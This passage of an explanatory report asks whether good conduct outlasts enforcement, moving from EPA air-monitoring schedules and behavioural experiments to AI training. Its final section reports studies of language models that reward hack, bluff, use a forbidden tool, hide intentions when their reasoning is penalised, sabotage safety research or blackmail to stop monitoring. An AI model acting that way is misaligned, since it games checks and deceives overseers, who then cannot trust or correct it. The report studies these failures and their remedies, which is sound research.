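A fixed inspection schedule has also affected air pollution in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in the air, and areas that exceed the limit face expensive controls on factories and can lose federal money for roads. Many monitoring stations sample the air only every sixth day to save money, and the EPA publishes the dates in advance.

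Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure pollution on the other five days. The satellite estimates particle levels from how the particles scatter and absorb sunlight, and it passes over at about 10.30 every morning whether or not the station is running. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 stations from 2001 to 2013. The air contained 1.6 per cent more particles on unmonitored days, a difference about as large as that between weekdays and weekends.

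This gap is hard to explain without the monitoring, because nothing in nature follows the EPA's six-day calendar. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to follow the calendar, and found no gap around stations that sampled every day or around some 800 stations that kept to the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. The gap disappeared when a station closed. It was much larger, at over 7 per cent, when a county's recent pollution had been close to the limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been clean.

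Evidence from stations that closed suggests that polluters did not offset cuts on monitored days by emitting more on the others. After the closures, pollution rose on days that would have been monitored and hardly changed on the rest. So monitoring reduced pollution, but only on one day in six. If that day is 1.6 per cent cleaner and the others are unchanged, average pollution falls by less than 0.3 per cent, while the official record, based only on monitored days, shows the full 1.6 per cent. In a county near the limit, a recorded improvement of 7 per cent would mean a real improvement of a little over 1 per cent.

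Zou cannot tell from his data who was responsible. Factories rarely know how close their county is to the limit, so he suspects that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts. Local governments were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning, asking people to drive less and save energy, on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one. The difference amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, so warnings explain at most a small part of the cuts. Large gaps were more common in places with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and so can easily shift production by a day.

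The EPA's internal watchdog, the OIG, later analysed data from 2014 to 2020. Its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that particle pollution near stations that sample every third day was about 9 per cent higher on unmonitored days. Zou had found no significant gap at such stations. He did find one at stations that sample every sixth day, but the OIG's result for those was inconclusive. The two analyses cover different years and use different estimates of pollution, but their disagreement still makes the size of the problem uncertain.

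The watchdog also found that pollution was about 4 per cent higher when stations that are supposed to run every day were off. Local agencies operate these stations and could shut them down when they expect bad air. There are innocent explanations too; thick smoke, for example, might disable an instrument. Some stations had cleaner air when they were off, and EPA OIG found no evidence of deliberate wrongdoing at any particular site. Still, of the stations with worse air when they were off, 18 per cent would go from meeting the limit to exceeding it if the missing pollution counted.

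The EPA agreed to stop publicising the schedule and to use independent measurements to look for suspicious stations. Keeping the schedule secret will not help where polluters can see the monitor readings. In 2017, Texas began giving one company data from a nearby monitor every five minutes, and the company allegedly used the data to adjust its emissions so that the monitor would detect less. Oklahoma had given one of that company's plants similar access, but withdrew it after an allegation that a company was changing its operations to keep its readings under the limit.

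## Does good conduct last once the policing stops?

The cuts in air pollution that Zou found on monitored days ended when a monitoring station closed, so enforcement apparently had not made the polluters care about clean air. In several experiments, researchers test individuals in the same way, by giving them a reason to cooperate, taking it away and recording what they do next.

### Generosity after enforcement

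In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand had 96 people at a Harvard laboratory play about 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned 4 units each, and two defectors earned 1 each. In one version, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 5, and each pair had a 7/8 chance of playing another round. Defecting gained 1 unit at once but could lose 3 units in each later round, and players could expect seven more rounds, so cooperating earned more overall. In the other version, the defector earned 6 and the chance of another round was only 1/8, so defecting gained 2 units and risked less than half a unit on average. Most people learned to cooperate in the first version and to defect in the second.

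Everyone then made one-off, anonymous decisions. In one, the dictator game, they could give part of 100 units to someone who could do nothing in return. People who had played the cooperative version gave 22.7 per cent on average, and the others gave 9.5 per cent. In an online repetition with 237 Americans, the recipients had taken no part in the earlier games, so the givers were not just returning a favour to people who had treated them well. The cooperative group still gave more, 27.4 per cent compared with 16.5 per cent.

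The only penalty for defecting in these games was losing a partner's cooperation. Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand tested something closer to policing in *From good institutions to good norms*. They had 516 people play ten rounds of an online public goods game in groups of three. Some groups had no enforcement. In the others, each player had a 5 to 20 per cent chance of being inspected each round, and inspected players were fined 1.5 points for each point they had held back. People contributed about 83 per cent of their points with inspections and 46 per cent without.

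These fines were too small to deter a purely selfish player. A player gained 0.5 or 0.6 points by holding back a point, depending on the version of the game, while the expected fine was at most 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. Inspections may have worked partly by showing people what the group expected of them.

In a later dictator game with new partners, people who had faced inspections gave 32.4 per cent and the others gave 25.3 per cent. The gap was 11.6 percentage points when they played this game straight after the enforced one, but 2.6 points and no longer statistically significant when a different game came in between. The effect may have faded within minutes, although the difference between the two orders could be due to chance.

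Neither experiment followed anyone beyond a single session. They also lacked a group that went straight to the dictator game, so we can't tell whether enforcement made people more generous or its absence made them less so. The people without inspections may have become less generous because they had just spent ten rounds watching others hold back. In that case, policing protected existing goodwill, which is useful, but did not instil virtue that was missing before.

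Peysakhovich and Rand think that people carry over a habit but can overrule it if they stop to think. They gave participants three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The cooperative games had a clear effect on the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong, but no significant effect on the 31 who got them all right. If this explanation is correct, such habits will do little to restrain someone who works out when cheating is safe.

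### The penalty or the company?

A past fine might change people directly, or indirectly by making the people around them behave better. Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet (2018), in *Dynamic effects of enforcement on cooperation*, tried to separate these effects. Their participants played a series of prisoner's dilemmas, changing partners after each one. A random draw decided whether each game carried a fine for defecting.

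Late in the experiment, a fine in the current game raised cooperation by about 35 percentage points. A fine in the previous game raised it by five points, but this fell to about one point and was not significant once Galbiati and colleagues controlled for what the previous partner had done. People were 13 points more likely to cooperate if that partner had cooperated. A fine two games earlier had no detectable effect of its own, but a partner's cooperation still had a small effect three games later.

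The fines had almost no direct lasting effect. They had an indirect one because people who met cooperators went on to cooperate with others. This pattern could continue after the fines ended, but a few defectors could presumably stop it.

Galbiati and colleagues suggest that people pass on the kindness they receive. But in four comparisons with 572 people, Capraro and Marcelletti (2014), in *Do good actions inspire good actions in others?*, found no sign that people were more generous when their money had come from someone else's good deed. Receiving money from a kind stranger may, however, affect people less than playing several rounds with a cooperative partner.

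Early in the same experiment, however, Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet (2024), in *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law*, found that people who had just played with a fine were then *less* likely to cooperate. They propose that fines make it harder to learn who is sincere. Suppose half the players are sincere and always cooperate, while the rest cooperate 10 per cent of the time without a fine and 60 per cent of the time with one. A partner who cooperates without a fine has a 91 per cent chance of being sincere (0.5 / 0.55), but with a fine the chance is only 63 per cent (0.5 / 0.8). In the experiment, seeing a partner cooperate rather than defect raised later cooperation by 10 per cent when there was no fine, but by only 5 per cent when there was one.

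Both papers rely on the same 46 participants, so the figures are imprecise. But separate experiments are consistent with the second paper. In 2006, Laetitia Mulder and colleagues found that people who had experienced a penalty for defecting trusted their group less after it was removed than people who had never had one. When trust had been high to begin with, the penalty also reduced later cooperation. The honest people in such a group may not have changed, even though the others trusted them less.

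Temporary penalties don't always have this effect. In *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, Lefebvre and Stenger (2020) found that contributions to a public good did not immediately fall back to their usual level when penalties or rewards ended. Rewards had much more persistent effects than penalties.

### The day-care fines

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) describe a well-known case of a penalty that backfired. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by four in the afternoon. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, they introduced a fine at six centres chosen at random. Parents who came at least ten minutes late paid 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child. They removed the fine 12 weeks later. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per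 centre each week.

| Period | Six centres with a fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First four weeks of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

A common interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Economists call this crowding out, because an outside incentive displaces an inner motive.

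Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not involve guilt. The parents' contract did not mention a penalty for lateness, so parents might have feared that being late too often would lead to something serious, such as the centre refusing to keep their child. They learned from the small fine that this was the worst they could expect, and had no reason to be more afraid once it ended. In that case, the fine reduced the uncertainty that had discouraged lateness, much as a fixed timetable made the Chilean fish inspections more predictable. Nobody measured the parents' guilt or fear, so we can't tell from the counts of late arrivals which explanation is right.

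The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein also questioned the counts and looked into how Gneezy and Rustichini had collected them. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he complained that nobody had tried to check the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini responded by repeating the experiment at ten centres for 18 weeks, with managers who had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls (*The Second Day-Care Center Study*, 2005). Lateness rose again after the fine began, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families that had often been late before.

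This makes it less likely that the first result was an accident of record-keeping, though the same two economists ran both studies. By contrast, Americans who answered online surveys about an imaginary day-care centre said that a fine would make them less likely to be late, and their answers returned to their starting point once the fine was gone. But people may not know how they would react to a real fine, and $2.70 is a small price for ten more minutes at work. Gneezy and Rustichini suppose that a very large fine would have stopped the lateness.

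### Control as a sign of distrust

Control can weaken inner motives even while it is in force. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this by pairing players as principals and agents. The agent had 120 units and chose how many to give the principal, who received two units for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 units, depending on the version of the experiment. Most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum. Most of those who disliked being controlled said they took it as a sign of distrust. An earlier version of the paper, *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004), reports that most principals did not set a minimum, so they may have expected this reaction.

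Whether control benefits the principal depends on how many agents would have behaved well anyway. Suppose a generous agent gives 30 units if trusted but only 10 if forced to give at least 10, while a selfish agent gives nothing if trusted and 10 if forced. Setting the minimum makes the generous agent give 20 units less and the selfish agent give 10 more, so it benefits the principal only if more than two-thirds of agents are selfish.

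The loss may be smaller in practice. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated two versions of the experiment four times, with 476 people, in *Hidden costs of control* (2012). They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel its benefits. In another experiment, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both parties. This suggests that people object more to being singled out for suspicion than to having a rule.

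IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* reviews the wider research. Early studies often found that payments and penalties crowded out inner motives, but later ones found that incentives work in many cases. Crowding out is therefore a risk but not inevitable, and it seems most likely when people were already behaving well and the penalty is small or insulting.

### Enforcing a harmful rule

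In most of these experiments, people enforced a rule that was good for the group. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, changed the public goods game so that the group would be best off if nobody contributed. Each unit put into the pot returned 0.2 units to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.8 and the other three gained only 0.6 between them.

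People contributed an average of 0.7 units a round when they could not punish each other and 3.4 units when they could. Those who gave more than the rest of their group did most of the punishing, and those who gave less received most of it. Over 20 rounds, the extra contributions left each person 10.8 units poorer, not counting the cost of the punishment.

Abbink and colleagues then showed 115 other people the instructions, and in some cases a record of earlier play, and paid them for guessing which contributions most others would consider appropriate. More than half rated contributing nothing as "very inappropriate", although it was the best choice for the group. Among the 30 people who saw records of groups that could punish, those who saw more punishment condemned non-contributors more strongly.

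The players were probably following the rule that everyone should do their share, which serves people well elsewhere. Punishment kept them following it even though it made no sense in this game. Abbink and colleagues did not take away the power to punish, so they did not test whether the habit would last. But nothing in the habit experiments suggests that people carry over only good rules. A player who kept contributing here even when unobserved would leave the rest of the group worse off than one who cheated.

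### Authorities that people see as fair

The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people obey the law mainly because they consider the authorities legitimate, and that they judge legitimacy largely by whether police and courts treat people fairly. If so, police could produce lasting obedience by acting fairly, even if people learned nothing from the penalties.

Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), and 804 of them again a year later. Those who saw the authorities as more legitimate said they broke everyday laws less often, even after he controlled for how likely they thought they were to be caught. This is consistent with some people obeying for reasons other than fear.

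The study is weaker evidence that fair treatment *causes* obedience. People who respect the police may be less willing to admit to breaking the law. Those who rarely break it also have fewer unpleasant encounters with officers, and a strict upbringing could produce both respect and obedience. The interviews, held a year apart, help show whether respect or obedience came first, but they cannot rule out explanations like these.

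Stagnaro and colleagues surveyed 707 Americans and then another 1,705. People with more confidence in the police and courts gave more in a dictator game, but confidence explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in giving. These surveys have a similar problem, because trusting people might both think well of the police and share more with strangers.

An experiment can avoid this problem by changing how the police behave. In 2022, David Weisburd and colleagues reported a trial that randomly assigned 120 crime hot spots in three US cities to either specially trained or ordinary officers. The training taught officers to listen to people, explain their decisions and treat everyone with respect. Recorded crime fell by 14 per cent in the hot spots with trained officers, relative to those with ordinary officers. Yet residents of the two sets of hot spots did not differ significantly in how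 legitimate they considered the police, so something other than legitimacy may have reduced crime, such as how the trained officers spent their time. The 14 per cent fall also occurred while those officers were still on patrol, so it does not show how people would behave after they left.

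## Does penalising visible misbehaviour teach AI systems to hide it?

AI developers also need good behaviour to continue after enforcement ends. They correct a model's behaviour during training, then release it to do work that nobody checks closely. The models discussed here are mostly language models, which write text and computer code. Some also work as agents, using tools such as a search engine to carry out a task.

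### How rewards change a model

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, or weights, that determine how likely it is to give each possible answer. Reinforcement learning adjusts them by trial and error:

1. The model produces several answers to the same task.
2. A scorer gives each answer a number, the reward.
3. A training program changes the weights so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.
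4. The cycle starts again with another task.

The developer's real aim affects the model only through the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three common scorers: a model that predicts which answers people would prefer, another AI system acting as a judge, and an automatic check such as a set of tests for a computer program. All three reduce a complicated aim to a simple score, so good and bad answers can earn the same reward. For example, a scorer that checks only the conclusion gives a fabricated argument the same score as a valid proof of the same conclusion.

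Reward hacking means scoring well in training by exploiting a flaw like this instead of doing the intended task. If people tend to prefer long or flattering answers, a model may learn to pad its answers and flatter. If the scorer only runs tests, the model may learn to write code that passes them without solving the problem. Wang and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The model doesn't have to plan to cheat. Like the juvenile baboon that may first have screamed in real fear, it can find a trick by accident, and training then makes it more likely to repeat the trick.

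### What a penalty can reach

A scorer can penalise only what it detects. Suppose it accepts 70 of a model's 100 answers, of which 60 are correct and 10 exploit a flaw in the scoring. After the model is trained further, the scorer accepts 85 answers, of which 50 are correct and 35 exploit the flaw. The average reward has risen even though the model has got worse at the task.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that if the scorer is the only source of information about which answers are right, nobody can discover this from the training record alone. The record would look the same if all 85 answers were correct, and collecting more of it would not help. Developers need an independent check, as the researchers in Chile needed mystery shoppers to find the hake that inspectors missed. In Moya and colleagues' experiments, auditing some accepted answers reduced errors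 and increased the number of correct answers.

Independent checks take a lot of resources, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested how best to use a limited number of them. They started with a small model that was already cheating in about a quarter of its answers to programming problems. A basic check gave 3.5 points to an answer that passed and 0.5 to one that failed. A more thorough check could expose the cheating, but they could use it on only a third of the answers that passed.

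The reward an exposed cheat receives matters because training compares each answer with the others in its group. The table shows a group of 16 answers, of which four cheat and twelve fail honestly.

| Reward for each of the four cheating answers | Group average | Cheating answers, relative to average | Honest failures, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (undetected) | 1.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
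| 0.5 (the same as a failure) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (a penalty) | −0.25 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

If cheating answers get a failing mark, all 16 answers in this group score the same, which removes the advantage of cheating but doesn't discourage it. The penalty, by contrast, exactly reverses the original push towards cheating.

The choice of which answers to audit also mattered. A cheating answer gains most when few others in its group pass. If it is the only one of 16 to pass, it scores 2.8 points above the average, but if 12 pass, it scores only 0.75 above. When Li, Wang and colleagues audited the groups with the fewest passes first and applied the penalty, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten rounds of training. With the same penalty but randomly chosen audits, cheating ended between 36 and 56 per cent. The targeted audits also needed about half as many checks, because there were fewer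 passing answers to audit once cheating had fallen.

A severe penalty therefore reduced cheating here, and not just visible cheating, since the thorough check measured the result. Penalising what a model writes about its intentions is riskier. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for bad intentions in that reasoning left much of the misbehaviour in place but made them less open about it.

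### Judging the whole job

Another approach is to let the scorer see how a model reached its answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, gave three small models questions to research, along with a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the models learned to use the tool almost every time.

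They then retrained models that had already learned to cheat, adding a second model as a monitor. The monitor read the full record of each task and could accuse the first model of deception. A third model judged whether the evidence supported the accusation. If the evidence did, the first model lost reward and the monitor gained some. An unfounded accusation counted against the monitor. The table shows how often the models used the forbidden tool.

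| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarded for final answers only | With a monitor that did not learn | With a monitor that kept learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 48.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 24.8% | 0.0% |

With the learning monitor, the models answered 38 to 47 per cent of the questions correctly without the tool, compared with 16 to 33 per cent before this training. So they became better at the task as well as more obedient. A smaller monitor worked about as well on the largest of the three models.

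Deterrence depended on the quality of the accusations. In one test, Li, Liu and colleagues removed a check that the monitor's quotations appeared in the record. The judge still upheld 98 per cent of well-founded accusations, but it also upheld half of the flawed ones, and use of the forbidden tool stayed above 99 per cent. This fits the arithmetic of imperfect monitoring, in which a penalty deters less when it also falls on the innocent.

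The monitor also helped in a role-playing task where the models could admit or cover up a mistake or a bad motive. They were deceptive in 69 to 88 per cent of cases before the training and in 6 to 9 per cent after it. Another AI model graded this task, though it agreed with people on 93 per cent of a sample.

### Making honesty pay

Training can also discourage dishonesty by rewarding honest answers more. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked small models whether short programs contained a fault. A model that called a program faulty earned a reward r if it also gave an input on which the program failed, which a computer could check. A model that called a program correct earned a reward b without any check, so it received b even when it was bluffing about a faulty program.

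If the model finds a valid example with probability p, the honest answer earns more on average when

pr > b

For example, if b = 1 and p = 0.7, r must be more than 1.43. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven set-ups, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. Whenever pr was greater than b at the start, models avoided a lasting collapse into bluffing, although some bluffed more at first. When pr was well below b, honesty usually collapsed.

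Near the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the check was real. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the real check with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, as often as the check did at the start of training. In nine pairs of runs that began below the threshold, five of the nine models with the real check ended up mostly honest, but all nine in the lottery ended up bluffing. The real check made models better at supporting their honest answers, so honesty became more rewarding. Similarly, Nussim and Tabbach's smuggler had less reason to hide once he could earn a good living legally.

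Rewarding honesty too heavily caused a different problem. When pr was three times b, two models called about half of the *correct* programs faulty, because the reward for finding faults had encouraged false reports.

In one set of logic puzzles, honesty also partly survived a cut in the reward for it. A model first trained under generous conditions stayed at least 67 per cent honest after the cut, whereas the same model fell to between 4 and 15 per cent when it faced the lower reward from the start. The check stayed in place throughout, so this does not show that the model would have remained honest without enforcement.

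### When cheating spreads

The experiments described so far measured the behaviour that training rewarded or penalised. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that learning to reward hack could also change how a model behaved in other situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) says that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to much broader bad behaviour.

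The most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested was to tell the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The models still learned to cheat on the coding tasks, but the cheating did not spread to other behaviour in the same way. This method, called inoculation prompting, changes what cheating means but not the reward for it.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights are public. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail, and told it about ways to cheat. They then measured its behaviour on ten scales. In one test the model could blackmail someone to stop the introduction of a new monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

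Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on these tests. Models whose training instructions stated that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" cheated just as much by the end, but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. The comparison used five training runs of each kind, all starting from the same model. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from such instructions, known as inoculation prompting, so their effect may depend on the model or the tasks.

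Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model beforehand that reward hacking was acceptable, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but what it said poorly predicted how learning to cheat would affect it. After it learned, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents.

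Inoculation may also leave some misalignment in place. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad examples, such as code with unrequested security flaws, and tried several ways to stop the bad behaviour spreading. One was to mix the flawed code with harmless conversations. When flawed code made up a fifth of the examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but to 22 per cent when the instructions asked for answers in a format that resembled the code it had trained on.

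Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations reduced misalignment in a model previously trained only on bad code, but did not quite eliminate it. Inoculation prompting also left some misalignment. In one experiment, a later OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, was trained on its own deliberately false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that explained the falsehoods. It showed no misalignment when Dubiński and colleagues gave it an innocent or opposite instruction, but 12 per cent of its answers were misaligned when they repeated the training instruction.

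Prompts that resembled the training examples brought out the misaligned answers, so these models had not necessarily learned to hide anything. A person who cheats only when alone, by contrast, is responding to the absence of witnesses. The practical difficulty is similar, however, because a developer who asks only ordinary questions could conclude that the problem has gone.

### Training for honesty

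In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported on training models not to take covert actions. Li, Liu and colleagues object that this kind of training relies on a fixed set of situations and on rules written by people, so it may not cover new cases. The models also often recognised when they were being tested, and good behaviour in a test that a model recognises is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

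In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published an experiment on confession. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), their models completed a task and then wrote a separate account of what they had done. The reward for an honest account did not depend on how well the model had done the task, and the accounts rarely left out misbehaviour. This makes cheating easier to find but may not reduce it, because a model can keep the reward it got by cheating and earn another for admitting it. Li, Liu and colleagues also point out that a model can confess only to faults it recognises.

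In the broadest attempt to reduce deception, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models. The researchers studied deception in Gemma-2-2B, and defined it as saying under pressure something the model privately knows to be false. Each method had about 30 minutes to train its model. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five tests of the same misbehaviour, and rejected methods that made the model significantly less capable.

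Each fault also had one test that the agents never saw. The highest-scoring methods improved the models' results on these hidden tests for all ten faults, which suggests that the models had not just learned to pass particular tests. The best method for reducing deception also made the model more honest in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and it worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Training against only one test at a time did not produce improvements that carried over.

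In experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made models more likely to notice they were being tested. This at least partly addresses the problem with the September 2025 results. But they did not examine whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, where reward hacking might bring deception back.

Chen and colleagues found that the agents doing the research also cheated, in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of the cheating was fairly crude, with agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. The true number may be higher, because this count includes only the cases the monitor found.

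*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found a smaller improvement in tests of models with a business incentive to deceive customers. Training for honesty reduced one model's deception rate from 21 per cent to 17 or 18 per cent, while training for business results raised it to between 23 and 25 per cent. Both changes were in the expected direction, but most of the deception remained after honesty training.

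### How far does the parallel with social policing go?

OpenAI compares reward hacking with the way people exploit loopholes, for example by claiming subsidies meant for others or lying about a birthday to get free cake. This comparison covers rule-breakers, not the groups that police them. The comparison with social policing is this report's inference from the two bodies of research, and none of the experiments above tested it.

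The clearest similarity is that a training program, like a band or a fisheries inspector, can respond only to the offences it detects. Fewer detected offences therefore don't necessarily mean better conduct.

In the economic model of concealment, a heavier fine makes offenders spend more on hiding. An AI model in training can likewise learn to change what the scorer sees instead of its conduct, if that is easier to learn and raises the reward just as well. The danger depends on how closely what the scorer sees is tied to what the model does. Li, Wang and colleagues applied a severe penalty to cheating that an independent check had confirmed, and cheating fell almost to zero. OpenAI penalised statements of intent, which a model can change without changing what it does. Harsh penalties therefore do not always produce concealment in AI systems, and the greater risk seems to come from penalising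 a sign of misbehaviour rather than the misbehaviour itself.

A major difference is that training changes the offender. If killing bullies made early humans calmer, it did so over many generations by removing people with a heritable tendency to bully. Training adjusts the weights of a single system, and those weights also affect behaviour that nobody has rewarded or penalised. This can help the developer, as when honesty carried over to a hidden test, or hurt the developer, as when cheating on code spread to sabotage. Because training resembles individual learning, models of how deceivers spread through a population do not apply to it directly.

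However, developers do select among finished versions. Chen and colleagues' agents tried about 150 methods for each fault and kept those with the best scores. Choosing the highest of many imperfect scores favours models that were lucky or happened to suit the tests, as well as models that really improved. A hidden test reduces this problem only as long as developers don't also use its score to choose models.

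Developers can also leave a source of information unpunished, which human groups mostly cannot do. OpenAI recommends against putting strong pressure on a model's written reasoning, so that developers can keep reading it for signs of misbehaviour. The Chilean researchers likewise kept their mystery shoppers' findings from the inspectors. But villagers can hardly promise to forget a confession, whereas a developer can keep what it learns from the reasoning out of the reward.

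The same freedom lets developers reward models for admitting faults. A child who expects a beating may be better off lying. In OpenAI's confession training, admitting a fault did not reduce a model's reward for the task, and denying it could lose the model its reward for honesty. A school that tried this would have to let children keep whatever they had gained by breaking the rules. A developer can let a model keep such gains during training and use its confessions to repair the scorer.

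Developers can also look inside a model, whereas people have to judge each other by expressions and reputation. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to a model's internal activity before training, then applied it to ten versions that had learned to bluff on logic puzzles. Given a random pair of puzzles with different answers, the classifier still ranked them correctly 92 to 99 per cent of the time. Its original dividing line between the two answers no longer worked, but the models still contained the information that their answers misreported. The classifier did much better than people do at spotting lies, although the tasks are very different and it needed examples with known answers.

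Using such a classifier in training brings back part of the original problem, because the model may change in ways that make the classifier less accurate. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that training with information from inside a model could suppress reward hacking. In some versions the original detector became much less reliable, but refitting it to the trained model restored its reliability. Being able to inspect a model's internals is therefore an advantage, provided that developers keep checking that their detectors still work.

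Models also differ from people in that they have no evolved interest in escaping blame. Cephu had reasons to deny his offence before anyone accused him, including his share of the meat and his place in the band. A penalty in training changes a model's weights, but it need not cause anything like fear or shame. Models could still learn to avoid oversight, because they are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of people who avoid punishment. Some of Jose and Stastny's models used blackmail to prevent monitoring.

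The last difference, a less encouraging one, is that a model in training cannot seek out a scorer that rewards sincerity, and it gains nothing from being trustworthy in ways the reward does not measure. In Frank's theory and in the envelope game, honest people benefit because they attract partners who would avoid a cheat. Customers can switch to another company's model, and a developer that expects this has a reason to make its models honest. But customers see only some of what a model does, and they may prefer one that flatters them.
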